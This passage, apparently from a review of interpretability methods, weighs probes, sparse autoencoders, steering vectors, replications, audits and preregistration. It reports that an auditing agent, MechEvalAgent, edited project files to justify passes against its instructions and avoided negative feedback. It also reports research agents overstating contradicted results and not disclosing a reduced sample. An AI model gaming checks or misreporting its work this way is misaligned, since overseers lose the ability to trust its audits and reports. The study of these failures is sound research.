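The probe beats guessing by 28 points, but a probe on a model with random weights gets 20 of those points. The remaining eight points amount to 16 of the 200 reviews. If the two probes made independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 17 points, so there might be no gap. With 1,000 reviews and the same eight-point gap, it would run from about 4 to 12. The user should also try more than one set of random weights. If one of 20 random models reached 78%, the p-value would be 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

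| Claim | Do these results support it? |
|---|---|
| A probe can read sentiment from layer 8 | Yes |
| Training made sentiment easier to read there | Yes, if the gap holds up with more reviews and more random models |
| The model's layers work out the sentiment | No, because the trained word vectors alone might give 78% |
| The model uses this information in its answers | No, this requires an intervention |

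The user could test the third claim by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers, as in the experiment on place names. A tool that displayed only "78%" would encourage users to make all four claims.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) present a similar problem, because people judge their features partly by how well the labels fit. In the usual test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label, then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active.

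In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the labels for SAE features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. When the team replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell to around chance. The labels for the random models were therefore correct, but they described the input text rather than anything the models had learned.

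The features did differ between random and trained models. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word 'bridge'" is easy to write and scores well, so simple features raise the average score as much as abstract ones do. The problem is not universal. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess.

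Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, for example, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained the rest. The restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
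| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines were only partly random. The unfrozen part of each SAE could still learn from 500 million tokens, and one version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The results show that these scores aren't enough to establish that trained features are meaningful, though they don't rule it out. The team also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

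### Simple methods as rivals

When there is no known right answer, researchers can test whether a method performs a task better than a simpler method does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. Two of the five researchers had helped build the main sparse autoencoders they tested.

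They imagined a practitioner who tries several standard probes, picks the best on one set of data, and measures its accuracy on separate test data. They then added probes built from SAE features to the options. An SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test accuracy fell slightly. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They note that they could have made SAEs look better by training many SAE probes and choosing the one that did best on the test data.

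Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The three ratings were then combined:

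steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

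Probes detect concepts well, but counting the words in a text, without looking inside the model, works nearly as well. This may be partly because another language model wrote the test texts, which can make their vocabulary predictable.

The table also shows that how well a probe detects a concept is a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model. The probe's direction was among the best for detecting concepts but worse than an SAE feature for steering. A no-code tool that turned a probe into a steering vector with one click would encourage users to expect good probes to steer well.

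### How often steering goes the wrong way

An average steering score can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets about its personality and attitudes, using the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

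A user who tries one prompt at a time can easily miss a failure rate of one third. If the failures were independent, three prompts would all succeed about 30% of the time.

The choice of behaviour seems to matter more than how the user builds the vector. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts and found that none was clearly best. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already measured how much the effect of steering varied from question to question on 40 datasets, and found that this variation was moderately correlated (0.47) between a Llama model and a Qwen model. This suggests that part of the unreliability comes from the dataset, although on many datasets steering was more erratic in one model than in the other.

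A user can check in advance whether steering is likely to work. Braun and colleagues found that it worked better when the activation differences being averaged pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, the average may not represent any of them. In a master's thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

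The number of examples matters too. Vectors built from different random samples of 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. A tool that requires only a few examples could therefore give two careful users quite different vectors for the same behaviour.

More examples won't help if they share an irrelevant property. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts using examples that were about 90% from one group of topics. These vectors pointed mostly towards the topic and scored 46% lower on AxBench than vectors built from balanced examples. A user who collected polite messages mainly from hotel reviews might get a vector that makes the model talk about hotels.

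### Prompting, random vectors and side effects

Prompting beat every steering method in the original AxBench comparison, and the gap was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was partly unfair to SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. They relabelled features by matching them to human-written tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. Part of the improvement may come from selection, since they kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. But when they sampled Neuronpedia's labels at random, they got roughly the same poor results as AxBench. Label quality matters for no-code tools because their users usually choose a feature by its label.

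Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap or reversed it. Xenos and colleagues filter out directions that a concept shares with other concepts before they steer. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Plain averaging | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
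| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 74.3 on emotions and plain averaging scored 58.6, so this table is not enough to conclude that ordinary steering beats prompting on three tests out of four. The prompts were also short instructions, and more carefully written ones might have done better. The new method's advantage is more consistent, and 23 human raters ranked the methods on AxBench in the same order as the automatic judge.

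Models score above zero on this benchmark even without steering. The unsteered column shows scores between 0.15 and 0.17, about the same as the 0.165 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAE features. The two teams used different judges and concepts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they raise the possibility that many of those features did almost nothing useful.

None of these studies includes a random vector of the same length as the steering vector in its main comparisons, although this would be one of the easiest controls to run. Adding a random vector is unlikely to make a model write about a chosen concept, but it could easily change a multiple-choice answer, because almost any added vector will make one answer letter somewhat more likely than the other. Without that control, a user who sees an answer flip can't tell whether the vector's direction mattered or only its size.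 The closest evidence comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who found that removing random features flipped far fewer answers than removing selected ones.

Steering also has side effects. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made replies follow the user's instructions less well. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering modestly reduced performance on unrelated tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAE features "controlled" damage and consider it better suited to research than to products. All of these steering studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the failure rates and side effects could differ in larger models.

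### Useful without a correct explanation

Many people who use probes and steering vectors don't need to know how the model works. Kantamneni and colleagues list practical uses of probing, such as detecting safety-relevant properties, removing knowledge from a model, and catching models that researchers have trained to misbehave on cue. A company that wants to flag angry messages might be satisfied with the probe that scored 78%, even though a probe on a random network scores 70%. It would only need to check whether a cheaper method, such as counting words, does as well.

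This reply is good when the claim is only that a tool works, and when the user has tested it on new data, compared it with the simplest alternative and measured its side effects. The new steering method's results on truthfulness nearly meet that standard. SAE probes did not meet it on Kantamneni's datasets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this practical view, but warns that tests of usefulness can also produce false discoveries without a null baseline or an estimate of uncertainty.

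The reply fails when someone uses a method's success as evidence for an explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that steering can reassure researchers that a feature's label is true and not an accident of the dataset. Steering can support the modest claim that turning up a feature makes the model write about baseball, but it doesn't establish that the model normally relies on that feature to do so.

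Steering also can't establish that a vector is the model's only direction for a behaviour, because nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. Braun and colleagues' seven prompt formats produced vectors that worked about equally well, yet some pairs were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 (1 would mean the same direction). *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sycophancy, where vectors trained for one layer were nearly perpendicular to those trained for all layers together. The paper notes that this is fine if the goal is performance but makes the vectors harder to interpret.

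Users may also need some explanation to predict where a tool will stop working. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an SAE probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and it did badly on sentences in other languages. One of its eight features was about living rooms, but another was about objects and materials in scientific experiments. When they kept only the most relevant feature, the probe did slightly better on the other languages. Keeping only one feature also helped on a second dataset, but on a third the probe needed all eight.

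## Attempts to repeat and audit published interpretability work

Controls and re-analyses can show that a method is fragile, but not how often interpretability findings hold when someone else repeats them. There seems to be no field-wide estimate of that rate. The Open Science Collaboration got its figure for psychology by repeating 100 published studies. The closest equivalents in interpretability are an audit of 30 projects and some separate replications, mostly of results that happened to interest the people repeating them.

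### An audit of 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that audits interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. By February 2026 they had tried it on 30 projects. Ten were code and data repositories that human researchers had published with their papers, including the one for ROME. The other 20 came from an AI research agent, which tried to rediscover known results in ten of them, such as the John-and-Mary circuit, and worked on open questions in the rest, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

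MechEvalAgent works through a checklist. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, it checks whether the code runs and whether a fresh session of the same AI model, without access to the report, gets the same results. For generalisability, one successful example on a new model or new data is enough to pass.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Failing a reproducibility check didn't necessarily mean that a project's findings were false. Many failures came from missing packages, models that wouldn't load or arrays of the wrong shape, and the research agent often fixed such errors in the next block of code. A project could also fail for repeating a block of code instead of writing a reusable function. On that item, MechEvalAgent agreed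 with human judges only 30–40% of the time.

The scoring rule also raised the failure rate. Bai and colleagues ran each audit three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. If each check failed by mistake in 2% of runs, and these mistakes were independent, a flawless project would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of ten reproducibility checks across three runs (1 − 0.98³⁰).

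The results for individual coherence checks are more informative. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Fault | Projects, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No adequate measure of uncertainty for the key results | 24 |
| Planned steps missing from the code | 7 |
| Choices or conclusions without enough justification | 7 |
| Effects too small to support the conclusions | 2 |
| Conclusions that contradict the recorded results | 1 |

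All 20 of the research agent's projects lacked an adequate measure of uncertainty, as did four of the ten human ones. This fault alone accounts for the 80% figure. A finding without error bars is hard to judge, but it may still be true.

The contradictory conclusion came from the agent's attempt to find the John-and-Mary circuit. The circuit it found scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have memorised the published conclusion during training.

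In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. This choice made its result look worse, but a reader of the report couldn't have known about it, and the human judge didn't notice it.

The human repositories also had gaps. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

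Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one judging each project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. The judges rated its audits above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own team's tool, and an independent panel might have rejected more of the 51.

When Bai and colleagues did not let the auditing agent run the code, its agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45%, whether they showed it only the report or let it read the code.

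### Two accounts of one mechanism

Auditing projects one at a time can miss a contradiction between two of them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both studied how neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third of the same kind. For example, a quarter turn followed by a half turn gives a three-quarter turn.

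Both papers passed peer review and seemed credible, but they gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, each earlier paper was partly right, and their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

Rerunning either study alone would not have revealed or resolved the contradiction. The outcome is fairly reassuring, because neither account turned out to be simply false. But anyone who relied on one of them before 2025 had only part of the explanation and could not have known which part.

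### Replications by Second Look Research

Researchers have little incentive to repeat one another's work. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Zephaniah Roe wrote that several well-received AI safety papers were proving hard to replicate. Roe called one "mostly false" and said its statistics looked good because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe didn't name the papers or say whether they concerned interpretability, so this is only an anecdote.

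Roe estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. Several readers offered money, including one who pledged $250 for a good-faith attempt and $250 more if a third party agreed that the paper did not replicate. Paying extra for failures would create a bias towards finding them, much as journals create a bias when they favour positive results.

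Roe has since supervised work at Second Look Research, whose summer fellows repeat AI safety studies. One of its replications, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, repeats an experiment that Lindsey (2025) ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt tells a model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The experimenter measures how closely the model's activations align with the direction that represents the word.

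The fellowship team tested 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In every model, the activations pointed more towards the word when the prompt said to think about it. The team also used a null baseline, the range of scores for unrelated words, whereas some of Lindsey's comparisons had used zero as the baseline.

Google's Gemma models gave noisy results until the team subtracted an average activation from each measurement. The correction was reasonable because Gemma has a few extremely large activations that swamp the rest. The team also published the uncorrected results. Someone using a tool without this correction might have reported that the finding failed on Gemma.

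The effect generalised widely in the replication. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters showed it, and its strength had no clear trend with size. The team therefore doubts that the effect involves metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The instruction may simply mark certain words as worth attending to, as Lindsey had already suggested. Testing this explanation would require experiments on the attention heads.

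The fellowship also encountered practical obstacles. Second Look Research reports in *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* that the code for some papers was incomplete, used different settings from the paper, or was not public. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. Once a replication works, adding a new model can take a single command, and rerunning a paper usually costs no more than $5,000. The organisation plans to rerun its replications on new models and post a notice even when it finds nothing unexpected, which would prevent selective publication.

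### Can a model notice an injected thought?

Several groups have repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, with less agreement. The experimenter adds a steering vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and steering strength. Lindsey took this as evidence that models can detect and report some of their own internal states.

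Outsiders can't add vectors to Claude's activations, so they have to use open models. In the terms used earlier, they are testing whether the finding generalises:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Named the concept on 20% of trials, but did badly on closely related tasks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No effect |
| Other large open models | Detected that something was unusual without identifying the concept |
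| Small open models | Effect easy to reproduce, but apparently due to noise from steering |

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) matched Anthropic's figure exactly by following its original procedure, then changed the prompts. Performance collapsed under changes such as asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. A user who had run only the original prompt would have seen an exact replication and missed this. They conclude that introspection isn't exclusive to very large models, but is fragile.

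*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports the null result. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. A failure on Llama can't refute a claim about Claude, but it is evidence against the broader claim that large chat models in general can introspect.

These experiments also differ in what they count as success. Under Lindsey's strict criterion, the model must both report an injected thought and name it. The same post cites Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that large open models could report an injected thought without naming it. Softer measures record whether the vector makes the answer "yes" more likely, and the post cites Godet's (2025) concern that steering may make a small model more inclined to say yes to any question. An experimenter can check this by adding the same vector and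 asking questions whose answer is plainly no.

Even the strict criterion has a weakness, because a vector for "oceans" tends to make a model write about oceans. Naming the concept therefore doesn't show that the model identified it through introspection. *Introspection or confusion?*, whose author was new to interpretability, attributes the whole effect in small models to steering noise. Such checks of well-known claims by newcomers are one benefit that wider access should bring.

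Established laboratories also check one another's work. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of Anthropic's findings on an open-weight model. His commentary appears in a set of outside commentaries on Anthropic's research, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### A tool that answers in plain language

Follow-up tests can also show how far to trust a published tool. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. It is close to the ideal push-button tool, since the user only has to ask a question.

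*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested released oracles and found many of their answers unreliable. When a logic puzzle lacked key information, the oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but a further experiment suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, its answers drew mainly on the oracle's own training.

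The oracles did work on some narrower tasks, such as detecting subtle steering before it affected the model's text. The paper describes the limitations as fixable. In the meantime, a user can ask the oracle the same question without giving it any activations. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activations.

### Agents that run whole studies

An AI agent can turn a plain-language request into a finished study. Silico offers this commercially, and *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does the same. In that system, one agent proposes hypotheses, another designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 methods, a third verifies the results, and a fourth decides what to revise.

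To test how well it conducts experiments, Wang and colleagues chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave Mechanist only the claim from each one, without the paper or its code. Three human experts scored the resulting studies:

| What the experts judged | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

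Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist. In one study, it replaced the required steering method with a more familiar one and used a fixed steering strength without searching for a suitable value. Mechanist used the required method and chose the strength using separate data. Its scores varied by topic, from about 90% on multimodal models to 67% on safety.

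These scores measure how soundly Mechanist tested the claims, not how many of them held up. A careful study that contradicted the original paper could score as well as one that confirmed it. This is the right way to judge an experimenter, but a count of the claims that held up would also be useful, because testing a claim without seeing the original study is close to an independent replication.

Mechanist also ran some of the controls that human researchers often omit. In a model that generates DNA sequences, it steered with a feature linked to helices, a common shape in proteins. The predicted helix content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature gave 43.2%. It also tried stronger steering, which raised helix content further but produced fewer valid sequences, so it chose a strength just below the level where this decline began.

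Another of its experiments shows why a finished paper still needs auditing. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to be unsafe, then trained a "student" model only on safe laboratory advice from that teacher. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student of a normal teacher. According to the main text, the teacher and student both started from Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher's starting model. The discrepancy matters because the standard version of the experiment starts both from the same model.

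The appendix also describes the student's training data inconsistently, saying in one place that the questions came from a laboratory-safety benchmark and in another that they were independent of it. The team adapted its test data from that benchmark, so the test would be less independent of the training if the first description is correct. The inconsistency may only be a drafting error, and the saved code and data should show which description is correct.

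### More claims or more checks?

Agents reduce the human time needed for both research and auditing. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, a person took an average of 2.3 hours to check one of the agent's open-ended studies, so checking 20 would take 46 hours. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour per study, or under ten hours for 20, and it worked without supervision. An organisation with the resources to produce agent-written studies therefore has enough to audit them too.

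Someone still has to decide which of the reported faults matter. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared ways of checking published studies outside interpretability. People with AI assistance did no better overall than people without it and found fewer major errors. AI alone reproduced 37% of the studies, which the team considers a lower bound on what AI can do. Newer agents would probably do better, but people may still be too willing to accept an agent's verdict.

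Agents can also be prone to the same mistakes. MechEvalAgent uses a fresh session of the same model to repeat a study, and that session may go wrong for the same reason as the original. Mechanist's four agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in its main case studies, though GPT-5.4, a model from another company, also reviewed the results. A different model seems a better auditor because it is less likely to share the original's errors, just as a different method is a better test of a default.

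Auditing agents can also be too lenient. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files, but found that it still tended to avoid giving negative feedback. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in Mechanist's work, although it can run without them.

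Whether agents reduce the number of unchecked claims therefore depends on how people use the agents. Mechanist builds verification into every study, but before anyone outside the project has seen the result. For an independent check, someone has to choose a published claim, run an agent on it and report the result.

### A public record of checks

Researchers already share many such results, but often where few people will find them. Lan and colleagues give the example of a LessWrong comment on the John-and-Mary circuit. A researcher had retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that an explanation implies should not matter. If the explanation is right, the model should still behave the same way. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, so it looked weaker than its published faithfulness score suggested. The researcher was unsure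 how to interpret the numbers, and a reader of the original paper might never learn of them.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for what they call continuous reviewing. Researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms of a single graph at any time after publication. Each claim could have its own page, with links to the evidence and assumptions it relies on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following the claims that depended on it. This would complement peer review, which usually ends when a paper appears.

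The platform would also give people credit for small contributions. A researcher could build a public portfolio of reviews, or be listed as a partial contributor to a result that others finished. Lan and colleagues argue that these incentives are needed because checking part of someone else's paper currently brings little prestige. They would have AI agents run code and trace chains of claims, and have people verify the output.

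A record of this kind could eventually provide the missing replication rate, but only if people posted successful replications as well as failed ones. People have less reason to write about a result they confirm than one they overturn, so a platform that relied on volunteers could make the field look worse than it is. Second Look's plan to report uneventful reruns would help correct this.

The proposal also depends on people using the platform, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. They hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. For now, someone who finds that a published circuit fails on new prompts will probably say so in a forum comment, which the next person to load that circuit into a no-code tool is unlikely to see.

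## Preregistration and built-in controls as guardrails

Replications and audits catch an unsound finding only after publication. Researchers can act earlier by preregistering, which means publicly committing to a plan before they see any results, or by using tools that run the necessary controls automatically. Psychologists and economists have preregistered enough studies for others to measure what changed. The evidence for built-in controls is more scattered, and much of it comes from outside interpretability.

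### What preregistration has changed

The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can add exploratory analyses later, but any change to the plan must be minor and needs the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

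Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers in psychology. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a count by Allen and Mehler in which 60% of registered reports had null results, about five times the rate in ordinary articles.

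One likely reason is that a journal can't reject a registered report because its results are disappointing. Elsewhere, results strongly affect what gets published. According to the same article, 98% of positive antidepressant trials get published, but only 48% of negative ones. However, researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format didn't change how they worked.

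Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan but no journal promises to publish the results, has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 studies on similar topics whose authors had not preregistered them. They left out registered reports, which two earlier comparisons had mixed in with other preregistered studies:

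| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | No registered reports | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest for registered reports and disappears when they are excluded. This suggests that the journal's promise to publish whatever the results matters more than the preregistered plan, but the four teams also counted results differently. Some counted only a paper's main hypothesis and others counted many more, which partly explains why the figure for ordinary papers ranges from 66% to 96%.

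Van den Akker's team also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they counted one result for each planned hypothesis. For the others, they counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones, which they think lowered that group's share of positive results. This could have hidden a real difference between the groups. Their 99% confidence interval is also wide enough to include one. If 68% of results in ordinary studies are positive, the figure for preregistered studies could be from about 55% to 79%.

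Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but it doesn't support that claim well. The average effect was somewhat smaller in preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale), though the difference was not statistically significant. Planning differed more clearly, with 55% of the preregistered studies basing their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others. The preregistered studies also had a larger median sample (216 participants against 116).

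A detailed plan seems to matter more than registration itself. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, by Brodeur, Cook and their co-authors, analyses 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A button that only timestamps a one-line hypothesis would therefore probably do little to reduce p-hacking.

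*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. The similar ratings for novelty and creativity are evidence against some researchers' worry that fixed plans discourage original work.

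In all of these comparisons, researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The comparisons also count positive results, while the question for interpretability is whether findings replicate. A field could publish more null results and still be wrong about many of its positive ones.

### What a plan can't repair

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that preregistration and open data are necessary but insufficient, because they leave in place a culture of pursuing publishable results instead of problems. Even if every finding replicated, psychologists might only be accumulating disconnected results.

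The criticism applies to interpretability too. In the two-route model described earlier, where components A and B can each produce the answer alone, a researcher could preregister the hypothesis that the circuit is A, run the usual test and confirm it. Another researcher could do the same for B. Both would have followed their plans and still been wrong about how the model works. Preregistration can show whether a researcher changed the test after seeing the results, but it doesn't improve a weak test.

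Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, doubt that any single reform suits all of science. They describe some scientists as wanting the literature to be a "Book of Truths", in which every claim is as reliable as possible, and others as seeing it as a "Book of Conversations", in which researchers exchange ideas that may turn out to be wrong. Strict controls make more sense for a Book of Truths. Most of what people do with a tool like PatchLens belongs in the Book of Conversations, and requiring a full plan before every patch would waste time. A plan becomes worthwhile when someone wants others to rely on the result.

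### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed her template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but most of it would suit a patching study. Researchers using it give the exact version of the model, including any compression of its weights, and the full text of every prompt. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and state in advance which analyses will test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. If they plan to check that a finding holds across several models or wordings, they list all of them beforehand and report every result, because testing three models and reporting all three is much better evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

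For pilot runs, researchers also have to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro gives the example of someone who tries 15 prompts before registering one. Trying that many may be a normal part of designing the experiment, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have picked the registered prompt for producing the expected pattern.

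Plans can also have stages. A researcher might write that they will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. They can adapt to the results because they fixed the rule in advance. In a patching plan, they could write that they will switch to better-known landmarks if the model completes fewer than 80% of the clean prompts correctly.

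Vaccaro disagrees with those who see no point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar. She argues that the low price makes preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. She compares such experiments to meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of published studies. Reanalysing old studies costs almost nothing, yet registries for planned reviews now have wide support.

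Vaccaro proposes the template but does not test whether it reduces false findings. The economics results are a reason to expect it to work better than registration alone.

Mahale's study of circuits shows that interpretability researchers can preregister their work. Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026, six days before the date on the paper. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each possible outcome and kept a dated list of every departure from the plan. The paper reports that one of the registered hypotheses, that claims drawn from discovered and random circuits would be equally stable, turned out to be false.

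### How to tell whether the plan came first

It may be harder to detect that a plan was registered after the fact for a patching experiment than for a psychology study. A psychologist who collected data from 200 people before registering a plan would have left records of recruitment and payments. A researcher can run a patching experiment on a private computer, see the result, and register a plan to run it a minute later, possibly without leaving any record of the first run.

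Vaccaro's template asks researchers to declare that they have not begun collecting data. She acknowledges that this can't guarantee honesty, but expects it to make a false statement more damaging to their reputation. Mahale's plan is a timestamped entry in a public code repository, which can show that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. An AI agent can also write plans as quickly as it runs experiments. It could register 20 plans and publish only the one that worked, so readers would need to see all of a researcher's registrations.

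A tool that runs on shared servers could provide better evidence that a plan came before the experiments. NDIF or Neuronpedia could record when a user locked a plan and whether that account had already run the same model on the same prompts. Anyone can download a small open model and experiment elsewhere, so the record would only inconvenience someone determined to cheat. But it would protect honest users from misremembering what they had done.

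Testing the claim on something the researcher could not have used would be more reliable. Another person could write new prompts after the registration date, or the researcher could name a model that its developer has not yet released. The new prompts should use different sentence structures as well as different words, because someone who has secretly run 10,000 sentences from one template already knows roughly what the next hundred will show.

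Interpretability researchers can replace much of the trust that preregistration requires with checks that other people can repeat. If a component passed the threshold by luck on 20 prompts, testing it on new prompts will usually reveal the mistake, whether or not the researcher planned the analysis in advance. New prompts won't reveal that a component passed only because the researcher chose probability over logit difference, but reporting both metrics will.

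### Controls a tool could run automatically

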